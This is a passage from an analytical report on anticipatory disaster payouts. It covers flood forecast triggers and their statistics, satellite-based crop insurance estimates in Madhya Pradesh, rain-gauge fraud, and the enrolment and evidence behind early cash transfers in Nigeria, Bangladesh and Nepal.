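People accountable for the money may also value the outcomes differently from the people at risk. *From Pilot to Policy* (Katch, 2026), published by the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, reports that strict audit rules used to make it hard for local authorities in the Philippines to release disaster funds before a storm. Officials under such rules have good reason to want a high threshold, because an auditor can see a payment for a storm that never came more easily than the harm from waiting. A law signed in September 2025 now lets Philippine authorities spend the money before a disaster and requires standardised triggers.

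### How little five floods prove

The low threshold's 80% hit rate in the invented hindcast comes from catching four of only five floods. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 28% to 99.5%. A trigger that catches 28% of floods in the long run has about a 2.5% chance of catching at least four out of five, and one that catches 99.5% has about the same chance of missing at least one.

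The high threshold, with 3 hits out of 5, has an interval of about 15% to 95%, which overlaps almost completely with the interval for the low threshold. The choice between them depends on the extra activations, where one hit in four gives an even wider interval of roughly 0.6% to 81%. The true share could therefore be well above or well below the 25% cut-off.

Data from more floods would narrow the interval, but slowly. With 40 hits out of 50 floods, it would run from 66% to 90%. At one flood every five years, recording 50 floods would take 250 years.

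Designers who test many triggers and keep the best one make the problem worse. A trigger that catches half of all floods in the long run has a 19% chance of catching at least four of five past floods. If designers test ten such triggers and their results are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will do that well. Triggers for the same river tend to succeed and fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but the best trigger's score would still overstate its accuracy. A fairer test uses data from years that were not used to choose the trigger.

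Including smaller floods, which happen more often, gives a larger sample, but this works only if the model forecasts severe floods as well as mild ones. Duku (2025) reports that both GloFAS and Google Flood Hub have low reliability in Africa, particularly for rare floods and when the timing has to be right. Duku was proposing a competing model, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a model that forecasts ordinary high water well will also forecast the floods for which a relief fund pays.

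### Lead time against accuracy

Forecasts are less accurate at longer lead times, so paying earlier means more false alarms, more misses or both. But people can do less with the money if it arrives later. A farmer with ten days' notice may be able to bring in part of the harvest, while one with two days may only have time to move the animals.

In the rule for paying early, v1 falls as the lead time gets shorter. Suppose an early dollar is worth 2.0 ten days before a flood, 1.8 five days before and 1.4 two days before, and v0 and w don't change. The cut-offs are then 20%, 25% and 50%. A forecast that gives a fairly low probability of a flood can therefore justify paying ten days ahead but not two days ahead.

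This still treats the choice as now or never. A fund that can wait three days and look at a new forecast has more reason to hold back. Imagine that the forecast two days ahead is perfect. The fund can then keep its money if no flood is coming, which is worth 1.2, or pay if one is, which is worth 1.4. Waiting has an expected value of

p × 1.4 + (1 − p) × 1.2

while paying five days ahead has an expected value of

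p × 1.8 + (1 − p) × 1.0

The two are equal when p is one third. The chance to wait therefore raises the five-day cut-off from 25% to 33%. Real forecasts two days ahead are imperfect, so the right cut-off is between 25% and 33%.

The source of the data limits how early a scheme can pay. The Mali Red Cross predicts flooding downstream from water levels measured upstream, so it can't give more warning than the time the water takes to travel, which is at most four days. *Assessing the riverine flood forecast skill of GloFAS and Google Flood Hub* compares this trigger with the physics-based GloFAS and Google's AI-based Flood Hub. Both models use weather forecasts, so they can account for rain that hasn't fallen yet. In areas of Mali that flood often, both were accurate enough to support action more than four days ahead, and the study suggests that a seven-day lead time could work. Both also cover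 a larger area than the current trigger.

Niger's flood scheme also uses measurements. The World Food Programme (WFP, 2025) reports that the river at Niamey reached 584 cm on 11 August 2025, passing the 580 cm threshold and activating the scheme. *Niger activates its anticipatory action framework as flood risks rise* (Larsen, 2026) reports another activation on 13 January 2026, when observed river levels at Niamey triggered the release of $5 million from CERF. Neither account mentions AI. Even when a gauge reading triggers the payout, high water may not cause a damaging flood.

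Storms can leave even less time. Cyclone Jude made landfall in Mozambique in March 2025, only 36 hours after the trigger. Katch reports that early work focused on preparing evacuation centres and issuing warnings. A national review later that year prioritised extending the lead time to 96 hours. Cyclone forecasts are usually less certain at 96 hours than at 36, so the longer lead time will probably bring more false alarms unless the threshold also changes.

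### Two-stage triggers

A scheme can avoid part of this trade-off by spending a little after an early, uncertain forecast and holding the main payment until a later one. Bangladesh's 2020 flood scheme worked this way.

The early stage can use a very low cut-off because it costs little. Suppose checking the payee list and alerting the payment company costs $20,000. Without this work, the $1 million would arrive too late to count as early cash. With the values used above, $1 million does $1.8 million of good if paid out before a flood and $1.2 million if the fund keeps it, so paying early gains $600,000. The $20,000 would be worth $24,000 if kept. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 4% ($24,000 divided by $600,000), provided the later forecast is reliable.

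*Anticipatory Action Plan (AAP) for Riverine Flood* (2025), by the German aid organisation Welthungerhilfe, describes a two-stage trigger for Numan, a district in Adamawa State in northeast Nigeria, where the Benue and Gongola rivers flood. Welthungerhilfe's partners Oxfam and the Nigerian charity CRUDAN carry out the plan. If Nigeria's weather agency forecasts above-average rain for June to October, about three months ahead, staff begin raising awareness and preparing agreements for cash and supplies.

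Releasing cash requires stronger evidence. The river at the Numan gauge must be above 4 metres between June and September, and staff must also have information that the Kiri or Lagdo dam is opening. This stage gives about three to five days' notice. The plan does not name an AI model at either stage. It budgets €172,801, including €113,909 for cash, and aims to reach 1,775 households.

Requiring both conditions should reduce false alarms, but it can also cause misses. If heavy rain floods the villages while both dams stay shut, the cash trigger is not met. The location of the Numan gauge is also a problem, because water from the Kiri dam reaches Luran, one of the communities in the plan, before it reaches the gauge. News of the dam opening could warn Luran, but payment still has to wait for the gauge reading.

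The Numan designers used river data but also adjusted the thresholds after meetings with residents, to fit both past floods and local views of the risk. Designers can learn from residents which water levels do real damage, something a short hindcast may not show.

The second stage can also be a measurement. When Cyclone Chido approached Mozambique in December 2024, the UN approved CERF money two days before landfall on condition that wind speeds stayed high. Katch reports that CERF released the funds once the winds were confirmed, and that field operations began within two weeks of landfall, compared with nearly two months for earlier allocations. The condition guarded against paying for a storm that weakened, but the help came after the cyclone.

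### Nigeria's Benue River trigger

A separate UN scheme on the same river, the 2025 flood framework for Adamawa, had $7 million ready before the flood season, with $5 million from CERF and $2 million from the Nigeria Humanitarian Fund, another UN-managed fund. A task team chaired by the Nigerian government designed the trigger with OCHA's data centre, using government data, and the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator endorsed the framework on 11 August 2025 (Katch).

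Anticipation Hub's *The UN and partners deliver anticipatory actions ahead of floods in Nigeria* (2025) reports that the forecast reached the threshold on 7 September and that Nigeria's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed it. WFP's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) puts the date at 8 September and reports that GloFAS predicted a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second within five days at Wuroboki, where the Benue enters Nigeria from Cameroon.

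WFP adds that the framework specifies a lead time of 14 to 20 days before the expected flooding, but doesn't explain how a five-day forecast could meet that condition. The water's travel time can't account for the difference. According to *2026 Flood Guide for Adamawa State* (2026), states downstream of Wuroboki have 48 to 72 hours before high water arrives, and Adamawa itself has less. Adding the full 72 hours to the five-day forecast gives only eight days.

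The longer period may have applied to an earlier stage, such as preparation, or been the scheme's original aim. In April 2025, allAfrica's *Nigeria Launches Plan to Prevent Floods During Rainy Season* reported that the planned trigger group was meant to allow forecasts up to two weeks ahead. An earlier stage fits less well with the review after the activation, since ReliefWeb's *Nigeria* lists creating multi-layered triggers among the review's priorities. The discrepancy remains unresolved, but the five-day figure is the better guide to the activation itself because WFP ties it to a named model, place and flow.

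Oni recounts in *Seeing the difference anticipatory action makes* that WFP's cash reached more than 73,000 people within 72 hours. At that speed, families would have about two days to use the money if it were released five days before high water, and about eleven if it were released 14 days before.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed. Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025) names both GloFAS and Google Flood Hub as data sources for the trigger, but does not explain how the scheme combined them. WFP's account of the day mentions only GloFAS, so the reported flow of 3,132 cubic metres per second came from a physics-based model. Flood Hub may have supplied a second condition, an alternative one or a cross-check. It forecasts only seven days ahead, so it could not have provided the lead time of 14 to 20 days alone.

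How a scheme combines two models can matter as much as how good they are. Suppose each model, used alone on the invented river, gives 4 hits and 4 false alarms. They miss different floods and share two of their false alarms. If either model can release the money, the fund catches all 5 floods but has 6 false alarms, and the payouts cost $11 million. If both must agree, it catches 3 floods with 2 false alarms, and the payouts cost $5 million. Without knowing the combining rule, nobody can say whether adding Flood Hub to the Nigerian trigger made payments more or less likely.

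The role of AI is clearer in another Adamawa scheme. Diaz and Royz report that the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, put Google's flood data directly into the trigger that released cash to 3,000 households. It is also using this approach in northern Kenya, where people previously had no flood forecasts.

The UN activation is hard to place in the two-by-two table, even in hindsight. The review's summary on ReliefWeb states that the flood came as predicted, which would make the activation a hit. But the *2026 Flood Guide for Adamawa State*, citing Nigeria's hydrological agency, puts the year's peak flow at Wuroboki at 4,122 cubic metres per second on 22 August. That was 11 days after the UN endorsed the framework and 17 days before the date WFP gives for the activation. On the day of the endorsement, the river at Wuroboki already stood at 6.69 metres, 0.19 metres above the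 first alarm level, according to Adamawa State Government's *Flood Alert Issued for Jimeta and Wuro-Bokki* (2025).

The August peak does not prove that the trigger failed. GloFAS estimates flow with a model, and its figures can run consistently above or below gauge readings, so a measured 4,122 is not directly comparable with a forecast 3,132. The river could also have peaked at the border in August and still caused damaging floods downstream in September, after more rain or water from tributaries. To score the scheme, an evaluator would need the GloFAS and Flood Hub forecasts from mid-August and the dates on which water entered the four districts where the scheme paid. The evaluator could then count the activation as a hit for the September flood and still record a missed event in August.

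## Faults in the data and baselines behind a trigger

A trigger can fail even when the forecasting model is good. The index may use readings from a badly placed or broken instrument, or from a satellite whose view was blocked by cloud. The threshold can also be wrong, because designers usually set it from past figures, which may be false or may come from an older version of the model.

### Stations, sensors and cloud

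Even an accurate thermometer at Carlisle can be a poor guide to the cold in Gilsland. A new station nearer the village would help, but it would have no past readings to base a threshold on.

When a sensor breaks, the way a scheme handles the missing reading can decide whether anyone is paid. In the earlier Cold Weather Payment example, daily figures of 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1 and 0 made the week just cold enough for a payment. If a scheme with the same threshold lost the reading for the coldest day, the other six would average about 0.2°C and nobody would be paid. If staff instead filled the gap with −1°C, the average of the days on either side, the week would average exactly 0°C and everybody would be paid. A scheme therefore needs a written rule for missing readings before the season starts. Outages are also more likely during the hazard itself, since a flood can wash away the gauge that should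 record it.

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, so cloud leaves gaps in their data. These gaps are a minor problem for a drought scheme but a serious one for crops that grow during a monsoon. *YES-TECH for crop loss estimation*, a set of slides on crop insurance in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, explains that the state uses radar satellites from June to October for this reason. Radar passes through cloud, but it measures how strongly the crop reflects microwaves rather than how green it is.

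### When a model update moves the index

A forecasting centre that improves its model may unintentionally change who gets paid. Suppose a flood fund wants to pay about once every five years. In a ten-year hindcast, the model's highest flow of the year passed 3,000 cubic metres per second in two years, so the fund set its threshold there. The centre then releases a new version that estimates every flow 10% lower, so some floods that would have triggered a payout no longer do.

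| Highest flows in the ten-year hindcast | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest flood | 3,400 | 3,060 |
| Second largest | 3,100 | 2,790 |
| Third largest | 2,800 | 2,520 |
| Fourth largest | 2,650 | 2,385 |
| Years above 3,000 | 2 | 1 |

The fund now pays once in ten years instead of once in five, although the trigger has not changed and the new version may be closer to the true flows. If the new version had instead estimated flows 10% higher, the third-largest flood would have reached 3,080 and the fund would pay in three years out of ten. At $1 million per activation, its average annual cost would rise from $200,000 to $300,000.

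The remedy is to re-run the hindcast on every new version before using it. In the table, the fund would see that a threshold of 2,700 restores the original two activations. Rescaling the threshold may not be enough for a real update, which rarely shifts every flow by the same percentage and may rank the past floods in a different order. Designers therefore have to count the hits and false alarms again.

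They can do this only if the forecasting centre supplies hindcasts from the new version, and ECMWF's AI model still lacks some of the hindcasts needed for its warning products. A fund can protect itself by naming the model version in its trigger and asking the centre to keep that version running until the season ends.

Replacing the measurement method has the same effect as a model update, often on a larger scale. Madhya Pradesh did this when it switched from weighing crop samples to estimating harvests from satellite data to settle insurance claims for its main crops.

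### How Madhya Pradesh estimates a harvest

India's national crop insurance scheme, the Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana (PMFBY), pays farmers when the season's average yield in their insurance unit, typically a village, falls below a threshold based on past yields. This average is an estimate made after the damage, not a forecast.

PMFBY has traditionally relied on crop-cutting experiments. Local staff pick fields at random, mark out a small plot in each, then harvest and weigh the crop. They generally do this 8 to 24 times for each crop in each unit, and India needs more than a million such experiments a year. In 2023 the agriculture ministry introduced an alternative called YES-TECH, which estimates yields from satellite images, weather data and models.

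Mahaur and Khurana (2026), in *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh*, studied the results for the Centre for Science and Environment (CSE), a research organisation in New Delhi. They report that 12 states have begun using the system, but most still rely mainly on crop cutting and give the technology a weight of 30% or 40%. Madhya Pradesh is the only major farming state to have gone straight to 100%, which it did for soybean, paddy and wheat.

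The state's science council produces the estimates. It first maps where each crop is growing, using machine learning to classify satellite images. An error in this map can carry through to the later steps, much as a wrong assumption about the crop once delayed a drought payout in Malawi. For soybean and paddy, the council then estimates the new season's yield with machine-learning models, including neural networks, trained on the past five years of satellite and weather data and the yields recorded by crop cutting. For wheat, it also uses a model based on plant science, which estimates how much sunlight the crop absorbed and how much grain that should produce.

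Field agents check crops on the ground, and by August 2025 they had 130,989 points to visit, 41% of them for soybean. District officials told Mahaur and Khurana that agents sometimes made these visits just to meet targets. The National Remote Sensing Centre and a committee review the estimates. If there are discrepancies, they also look at estimates from the insurance companies, which have money at stake because they pay the claims.

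The weather data are much coarser than the insurance units. According to the slides *YES-TECH for crop loss estimation*, the rainfall figures come from grids with squares 5 km and 25 km across, while a unit for a major crop may be as small as 50 hectares (0.5 square kilometres). Many villages therefore share one rainfall value, and a storm over one of them may barely affect it. The slides call for more weather stations and rain gauges.

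### One harvest, two payouts

PMFBY works out the payout with this formula:

payout per hectare = (threshold yield − actual yield) / threshold yield × sum insured

The "actual yield" is the estimate for the current season. The threshold yield is the average yield of the best five of the last seven years, multiplied by a percentage that the state sets. Mahaur and Khurana illustrate the formula with a table of two sets of past yields, presented as two villages. They set the percentage at 90% and the sum insured at Rs 42,000 per hectare.

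| | Village A | Village B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the best five years (kg per hectare) | 1,110 | 847 |
| Threshold yield (90% of the average) | 999 | 762.3 |
| This year's yield | 750 | 750 |
| Shortfall | 24.9% | 1.6% |
| Payout per hectare | Rs 10,468 | Rs 677 |

Both villages harvested 750 kg per hectare. If Village B's past harvests were as good as Village A's but somebody reported them too low, the false records cost its farmers Rs 9,791 per hectare. Everyone in the unit shares the same baseline, so farmers who had nothing to do with the false reports lose the money too.

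An error in the current estimate matters just as much. Remote-sensing staff at the insurance companies told Mahaur and Khurana that estimates could be off by 20–30%. In Village A, an estimate 20% too high would cut the payout from Rs 10,468 to Rs 4,162, and one 30% too high would cut it to Rs 1,009. An estimate 20% too low would raise it to Rs 16,775. In Village B, an overestimate of less than 2% would eliminate the payout.

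Errors do little harm if they affect the past and the present equally. If all of Village A's yields, old and new, were recorded 25% too low, the threshold would be 749.25 kg and the current yield 562.5 kg, but the payout would still be Rs 10,468. Falsely low reports from the past reduce payouts only when the current figure is more accurate. Switching from crop cutting to a better method can therefore reduce payouts, even if the new method is perfectly accurate.

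### Why soybean claims fell

Farmers in Bhopal, Sehore and Vidisha districts have demanded an end to the satellite system. Down To Earth (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2024, claims paid there fell from about Rs 2.2 billion to Rs 550 million for the monsoon season and from Rs 1.1 billion to Rs 93 million for the winter season. Makhan Singh Mewada, a farmer in Sehore, lost more than a third of his soybeans to rain and animals in 2025, and a year later he had received no payment or news from the insurer.

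Mahaur and Khurana spoke to about 50 farmers in 13 villages across the three districts. Large soybean growers were the most dissatisfied. One farmer in Sehore had received nothing for four years, despite losing more than 60% of the soybean crop in at least two of those years. Growers also described fields that looked healthy from above but had empty pods, and a local agriculture officer confirmed that this had happened in several places in Bhopal.

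State officials replied that empty pods probably resulted from farming practices or the choice of seed. Either may explain the loss, but the yield estimate should still reflect it. District officials doubted that satellites could judge soybean that farmers had sown at nearly double the recommended density.

The farmers also did not know how the new process calculated their losses or whom to ask to check the data. District officials often did not know either, so they could not answer complaints. The *patwari*, the village land official, used to visit the farmers' fields and could explain a claim.

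Insurers and officials explain the lower payouts differently, saying that large farmers used to press local staff to record low yields, which brought big claims at the time but also lowered the threshold. The insurers have an obvious interest in this account, but it is more convincing coming from small farmers, who told Mahaur and Khurana that their larger neighbours had used friendships with officials and politicians to win generous claims. An insurance executive also pointed out at a CSE discussion in May 2026, which Down To Earth covered, that claims had been high when production figures were high too.

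Manual surveys can also be rigged against farmers. In early 2026, the agriculture minister of neighbouring Rajasthan alleged that an insurer's surveyor had signed forms on behalf of farmers and officials. He said that 32,000 of the forms showed no damage where the real losses were 50% to 70%, according to Hindustan Times' *SOG to probe crop insurance irregularities in state*.

Most of the drop in the state's soybean claims came before satellites could have caused it or stopped false reporting. In figures from *YES-TECH for crop loss estimation*, claims relative to the area insured fell by 78% between 2020 and 2021, and the state only began its satellite pilot in 2022. Claims fell further in 2022 and 2023, then returned to about the 2021 level in 2024. State officials say that crop losses have been smaller since 2022, which could explain part of the decline, although farmers dispute this.

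The same slides compare the modelled yields with crop cutting in thousands of insurance units.

| Crop and season | Units where the two methods agree within 20% | Within 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Soybean, monsoon 2024 | 30% | 44% |
| Irrigated paddy, monsoon 2024 | 47% | 70% |
| Gram (chickpea), winter 2023–24 | 65% | 80% |
| Irrigated wheat, winter 2023–24 | 67% | 82% |

For soybean, the two methods differed by more than 40% in 2,264 of 5,266 units. They agreed least in some of the places where farmers have protested. In the group of districts that includes Bhopal and Vidisha, they differed by no more than 20% in only 28 of 391 units, compared with about half of the units in Neemuch and Mandsaur.

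These figures don't show which method is wrong, because a big gap could come from a bad model or from false crop-cutting results. To find out, somebody with no stake in the claims would have to weigh a sample of harvests and compare both methods with the result. Some districts in Maharashtra also show very large gaps, and Vinaykumar Awate, an agriculture official there, called for this kind of independent analysis at the May discussion.

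Mahaur and Khurana conclude that claims fell mainly because earlier reporting was false, not because the technology failed. They recommend that other states gradually move to 100% weight as well. Their interviews support the claim that manipulation took place but cannot show how much of the drop it explains. The study does not test the soybean estimates against independently weighed harvests, so the case for giving them full weight is weaker than for wheat.

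State officials accept the idea that the model inherited its errors from crop cutting, but this idea also has a problem. A model trained on understated yields would tend to estimate low yields now, which would raise payouts. It could still lower payouts in the villages that had exaggerated their losses most, because it learns from many villages at once and would estimate yields closer to the average.

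Officials expect the baseline to correct itself as satellite estimates replace the old yields. The formula discards the two lowest of the seven years, so the old yields will stop counting after five years of satellite estimates if they are the lowest and the state recalculates the threshold every season. Counting from the 2022 pilot, that would be in time for the 2027 monsoon season. Until then, Mahaur and Khurana suggest replacing the historical threshold with an "ideal" yield, though somebody would have to choose that yield and pay for any larger claims.

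According to the slides, the state will also improve its models every year. Each improvement could again shift the index while the threshold stays the same. The state could avoid this by running the newest model on satellite data from earlier years and using those results for the baseline.

The new system's clearest gain is faster payment. District officials told Mahaur and Khurana that claim payments used to arrive several years late, and paddy farmers in Jabalpur district have received payments after years without any. Payment is still slow, however. Prokerala's *MP CM transfers Rs 1,460 crore crop insurance to farmers* (2026) reports that the state's chief minister released Rs 14.6 billion to 1.05 million farmers, an average of about Rs 13,900 each, on 19 July 2026 for the monsoon season that had ended the previous autumn.

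Some villages received little or nothing from that round. Two farmers in Mandsaur district told ETV Bharat's Hindi service (2026) they got about Rs 50 per *bigha* (a local unit of land), less than their premium. In September, farmers drove more than 200 tractors through Bhopal district in a protest over satellite surveys and other grievances. Their leaders said insurance money for 2024–25 had still not arrived, according to Free Press Journal's *Over 200 Tractors Hit Roads As Farmers Rally Against Satellite-Based Crop Surveys* (2026).

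Critics also point to the insurers' income. NDTV's *Data Reveals Major Gap In Madhya Pradesh Farmers' Insurance Premium, Claims* reports that soybean premiums from 2021 to 2025, including government subsidies, totalled Rs 112 billion, while claims totalled Rs 34 billion. This gap deserves scrutiny, but it does not show that the yield estimates were wrong. In good years, insurers need to collect more than they pay out, and the period includes a year before the satellite system began.

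### The inquiry into one-rupee payouts

In late October 2025, farmers in Akola district, Maharashtra, wrote cheques to return payouts of Rs 3 to Rs 21 for crops that heavy rain had ruined. They called the money a mockery, according to The Week's *Farmers in Akola get Rs 3 to Rs 21 compensation* (2025).

On 3 November the national agriculture minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, ordered an investigation. IANS's *Strict orders issued to speed up farmers’ crop insurance claims* reports that he also cited farmers in Sehore, in his own constituency, who had received Re 1. He told the head of PMFBY to send staff into the field to check every claim of Rs 1 to Rs 5.

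Officials told Chouhan that some farmers had filed several applications for different fields and crops, and that the tiny sums were part-payments to be adjusted after surveys. He rejected this explanation, according to KNN India's *Agriculture Minister Orders Probe Into Nominal PMFBY Payouts After Farmer Complaints* (2025). He also ordered a review of how accurate the remote-sensing assessments were.

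None of these reports attributes the payouts to AI, and the formula can produce such small sums however the yield is measured. With Rs 42,000 insured, a payout of Re 1 for one hectare means a yield shortfall of 0.0024%, or about 24 grams in Village A. Chouhan mentioned payouts based on minute percentages of loss. A minimum payment would prevent insultingly small payouts but would not help a farmer whose real loss was large.

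No findings from the inquiry appear to be public. In March 2026 Chouhan told parliament that farmers across the country had registered more than 2 million grievances since January 2024 and that almost all had been resolved (The Tribune, *Nearly all crop insurance claims settled, Centre tells Lok Sabha*). He did not say how many complainants had received more money. He also said that insurers must pay 12% interest if they take more than 21 days to settle a claim (News On AIR, *Govt Modifies Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana to Ensure Transparency*, 2026), but this does not correct payments that are too small. That same month, an opposition politician was still citing payouts of Rs 3, Rs 8 and Rs 21 in parliament (Lokmat Times, *Insurance companies not giving full compensation to farmers*, 2026).

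### Tampering with rain gauges

Automatic instruments avoid the need to rely on a local official who might falsify a yield, but people can interfere with the instruments. A US government programme insures farmers and ranchers against low rainfall, based on measured rain rather than forecasts. Between July 2016 and June 2017, Patrick Esch, Ed Dean Jagers and others tampered with rain gauges in southeastern Colorado to make rainfall look lower.

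*Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, describes the simple methods Esch and Jagers used to tamper with rain gauges. Esch covered gauges with farm equipment, filled them with silicone, cut their wires or tipped over the bucket that collected the rain. Jagers usually laid the blade of a disc plough over a gauge in the town of Lamar. Both pleaded guilty. Esch was sentenced to two months in prison and Jagers to six, with combined restitution of $3.1 million. They agreed to pay another $3.5 million to settle civil claims.

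Newser's *Ranchers Fake a Drought, End Up Behind Bars* (2024) reports that weather experts noticed gauges recording almost no rain on stormy days. A whistleblower also brought a civil case. Schemes can run the same check routinely by comparing each gauge with its neighbours and with rain radar before they pay. The check works best when a person investigates mismatches, because a real storm can soak one gauge and miss the next.

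Someone could attack an AI forecast in a similar way, by altering the weather data the model receives so that it predicts a false hazard or misses a real one.

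## Enrolling recipients and getting the money to them

A family that is missing from the payee list or has no working account won't get the money, even if the data are good and the forecast is correct. The Cold Weather Payment largely avoids this problem because DWP already pays its recipients other benefits. Aid funds usually have to build the list themselves, and they have to do it before the flood season because a forecast five days ahead leaves no time to register a village.

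### Lists, addresses and accounts

The quickest way to enrol recipients is to use an existing list. In Bangladesh in July 2020, Covid-19 restrictions kept WFP's staff from registering people in person, so they took names from earlier UN programmes and government safety nets. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, report that WFP targeted 40,000 households, reached 38,000 of them by phone and paid 23,434.

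More than 14,000 households answered the phone but received no money. Bangladesh had 16 mobile wallet services, and WFP had time to sign a contract with only one, bKash. A family that used another wallet, or whose bKash account had lapsed, got nothing, although it was on the same list and faced the same flood as families who were paid. Accounts can lapse because of a new SIM card, a mistyped PIN or six months without use. Owners can reactivate them fairly easily, but WFP's callers told people only that they might qualify for money in the future, not that a flood was coming. Checking the accounts before the season, or adding a second wallet company, would have reached more people without a better forecast.

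The callers also checked that each person still lived in the area on record. This stops payments to people who have left the danger zone, but it misses people who have moved in since the list was made. Phone payments help people who move after they enrol. More than half of the unpaid households that Pople and colleagues surveyed had moved away for a time after the flood, and they would have been able to take a mobile wallet with them.

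### From 38,000 callers to 4,600 payees

Before its 2024 programme in Kogi, a state in central Nigeria, the US charity GiveDirectly had tried paying people ahead of floods in Mozambique and in Kogi itself. The Kogi attempt, in 2022, failed because the charity enrolled too few people and could pay only after the major flooding. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) describes the second attempt in Kogi, for which the charity built a new list of recipients.

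In May 2024, staff used Google's record of past floods, poverty data and advice from Nigeria's hydrological agency to choose six of 41 wards in the Ibaji area. The six wards contain 53 communities, each of which becomes an island when the water is high. Staff held meetings in every ward to explain who could enrol and to warn that enrolling did not guarantee payment. Residents then enrolled by dialling a short code, which works on a basic phone, and entering their age, location, identity details and bank account.

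| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Dialled the code within two weeks | 38,000 |
| Said they lived in one of the six wards | 18,000 |
| Answered the call centre | 15,000 |
| Passed the phone check | about 5,000 |
| Passed the check in person | about 4,600 |
| Received money before the flood peak | 3,250 |
| Received money after the peak | 1,400 |

Staff asked questions by phone that a local person could answer, such as the name of a clan leader or the nearest hospital. They then looked in person for the 5,000 people who had passed this check and the 3,000 who had never answered the phone. Community leaders helped confirm who lived in the area. GiveDirectly estimates that enrolling people by phone saved at least $80,000, and that a traditional field team would have needed a year to reach as many people.

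Most of the 33,400 people who dropped out were probably not eligible, since 20,000 of them gave an address outside the six wards. Others failed the checks because community leaders did not know them or because staff gave up after five calls and two visits. Nobody has published an estimate of how many real residents the checks rejected.

AI forecasts triggered the payments. The flood-modelling firm JBA used river forecasts from Google's Flood Hub to map where the water would spread and calculate how much of each community it would cover. A community qualified once the map showed at least 20% of its area under water. Staff also had a part in releasing the money, as they checked the forecasts every day against residents' reports of the river level.

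GiveDirectly sent $105 each to 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October. The flood peaked on 21 October, 15 days after the last payment. Flood Hub forecasts only seven days ahead, so the forecasts that triggered the payments must have predicted earlier rises in the river, not the October peak. Without payment and flood dates for each community, it is impossible to tell how many families had the cash before water reached their homes.

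In two wards, staff stopped payments to sort out doubts about people's identities. The remaining 1,400 people received their money on 24 October, three days after the peak. GiveDirectly says all 53 communities flooded that month, so the forecast was right that these people were in danger, and the delay came from the payee list.

The published totals don't show the delay. The summary at the top of GiveDirectly's own article counts all 4,600 people as paid before the peak, and Rest of World's *AI Forecasts Unlock Aid for Farmers Before Floods Strike* reports 4,463 paid before floods in August. The dated account of two rounds is more credible. The early payment was also smaller than the plan suggested. AFP's *Paying out disaster relief before climate catastrophe strikes* (2024) reported that those most at risk would get $320 at least three days before the peak, but GiveDirectly sent $105 first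 and another $210 to help people recover after the flood.

Stopping a whole ward's payments to deal with fraud harms genuine residents. If 5% of the 1,400 people were impostors, the pause would have stopped 70 fraudulent payments and saved $7,350, but 1,330 genuine residents would have waited until after the peak. Holding back only the doubtful cases would avoid most of that harm, provided staff could identify them.

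### Who missed out in Kogi

GiveDirectly acknowledges that its method misses some people. Enrolling required a phone, and in a 2016 survey about 15% of rural people in Kogi neither owned a mobile nor had access to one. These people are likely to be among the poorest and oldest. Some residents missed calls because they had left their phone somewhere to charge. Others had to climb a tree or a roof to get a signal. The in-person visits helped those who had dialled the code and then missed the calls, but not those who had never dialled.

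Poor people who had moved to higher ground before the programme began could lose crops on their old land and receive nothing. Some better-off residents were paid because GiveDirectly did not check incomes within the flood zone. Swindlers also charged people fake registration fees. The charity reported the swindlers to the authorities, gave its staff badges and sent a text message warning people that the programme had ended.

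Its evidence on what the money achieved is much weaker. Median weekly income among recipients rose from 4,500 to 10,000 naira, and the share facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7%. There was no control group, so these figures cannot separate the effect of the cash from the effects of the harvest, rising prices or the end of the flood. They also include the effect of the second, larger payment, so they are of little use for judging the value of paying early.

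### Whether early cash does more than late cash

Pople and colleagues used the Bangladeshi families without a working bKash account as their comparison group. They surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had chosen to pay and 2,235 that it had not, by phone, 10 to 12 weeks after the transfer.

In the paid group, 84% of households with children had given them at least three meals the day before, compared with 80% in the unpaid group. Life satisfaction was 19% higher, though still only about 2.4 out of 10. About 21% of paid households had moved livestock to safety before the flood, compared with 17% of unpaid households. In a smaller survey five months after the transfer, about 11% of paid households recalled going a whole day without eating during the flood, compared with 29% of unpaid households.

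The study was not a randomised trial. The two groups were similar in most ways the researchers could check, but the paid group had slightly more schooling, and the researchers had no data on income or wealth from before the flood. People who keep a wallet active may also be better at coping with a flood. More importantly for anyone choosing when to pay, the study compared early cash with no cash, so it does not show whether the same money would have helped as much a month later.

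The International Rescue Committee studied that question in Adamawa in 2022, using a trigger based on river and rainfall gauges. It registered every household in six flood-prone communities and picked 1,450 at random (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023, *Anticipatory cash transfer for climate resilience*). Half received about $400 on 27 July, and the other half received the same sum on 7 November, after the water had gone down. The early payment was only just in time, as flash floods had already cut three of the communities off from the main road.

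Households that received cash early took more steps to protect themselves before the flood. This difference partly reflects the study's design, because the other group was not paid until November. When researchers returned in December, the early group did no better on food or other spending. That comparison puts early cash at a disadvantage, because the second group had received its money only a month before the survey. According to the International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*, the late payment was delayed by about two months.

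The International Rescue Committee also says in its summary that early cash reduced harmful ways of coping, but the raw food figures do not show this. In December, 64% of the late group counted as food secure on an index of coping measures, against 59% of the early group. The trial also shows why the Kogi figures need a control group. The share of households with an acceptable diet rose in both groups, from a little over a third in spring to 94% in December.

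Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) report the largest recent trial in *Fast Action for Floods*. They randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive WFP's cash early or late, and in the first round surveyed 2,212 households in Nepal and 4,721 in Bangladesh. The triggers used physics-based GloFAS forecasts, combined in Bangladesh with forecasts from the national flood centre. In Bangladesh, the early group got $41 two days before the flood peak in July 2024, and the late group got the same amount about a month after the peak. In Nepal, the sum was $115, and even the "early" money started to arrive two days after the October 2022 peak, while the late group waited about six weeks.

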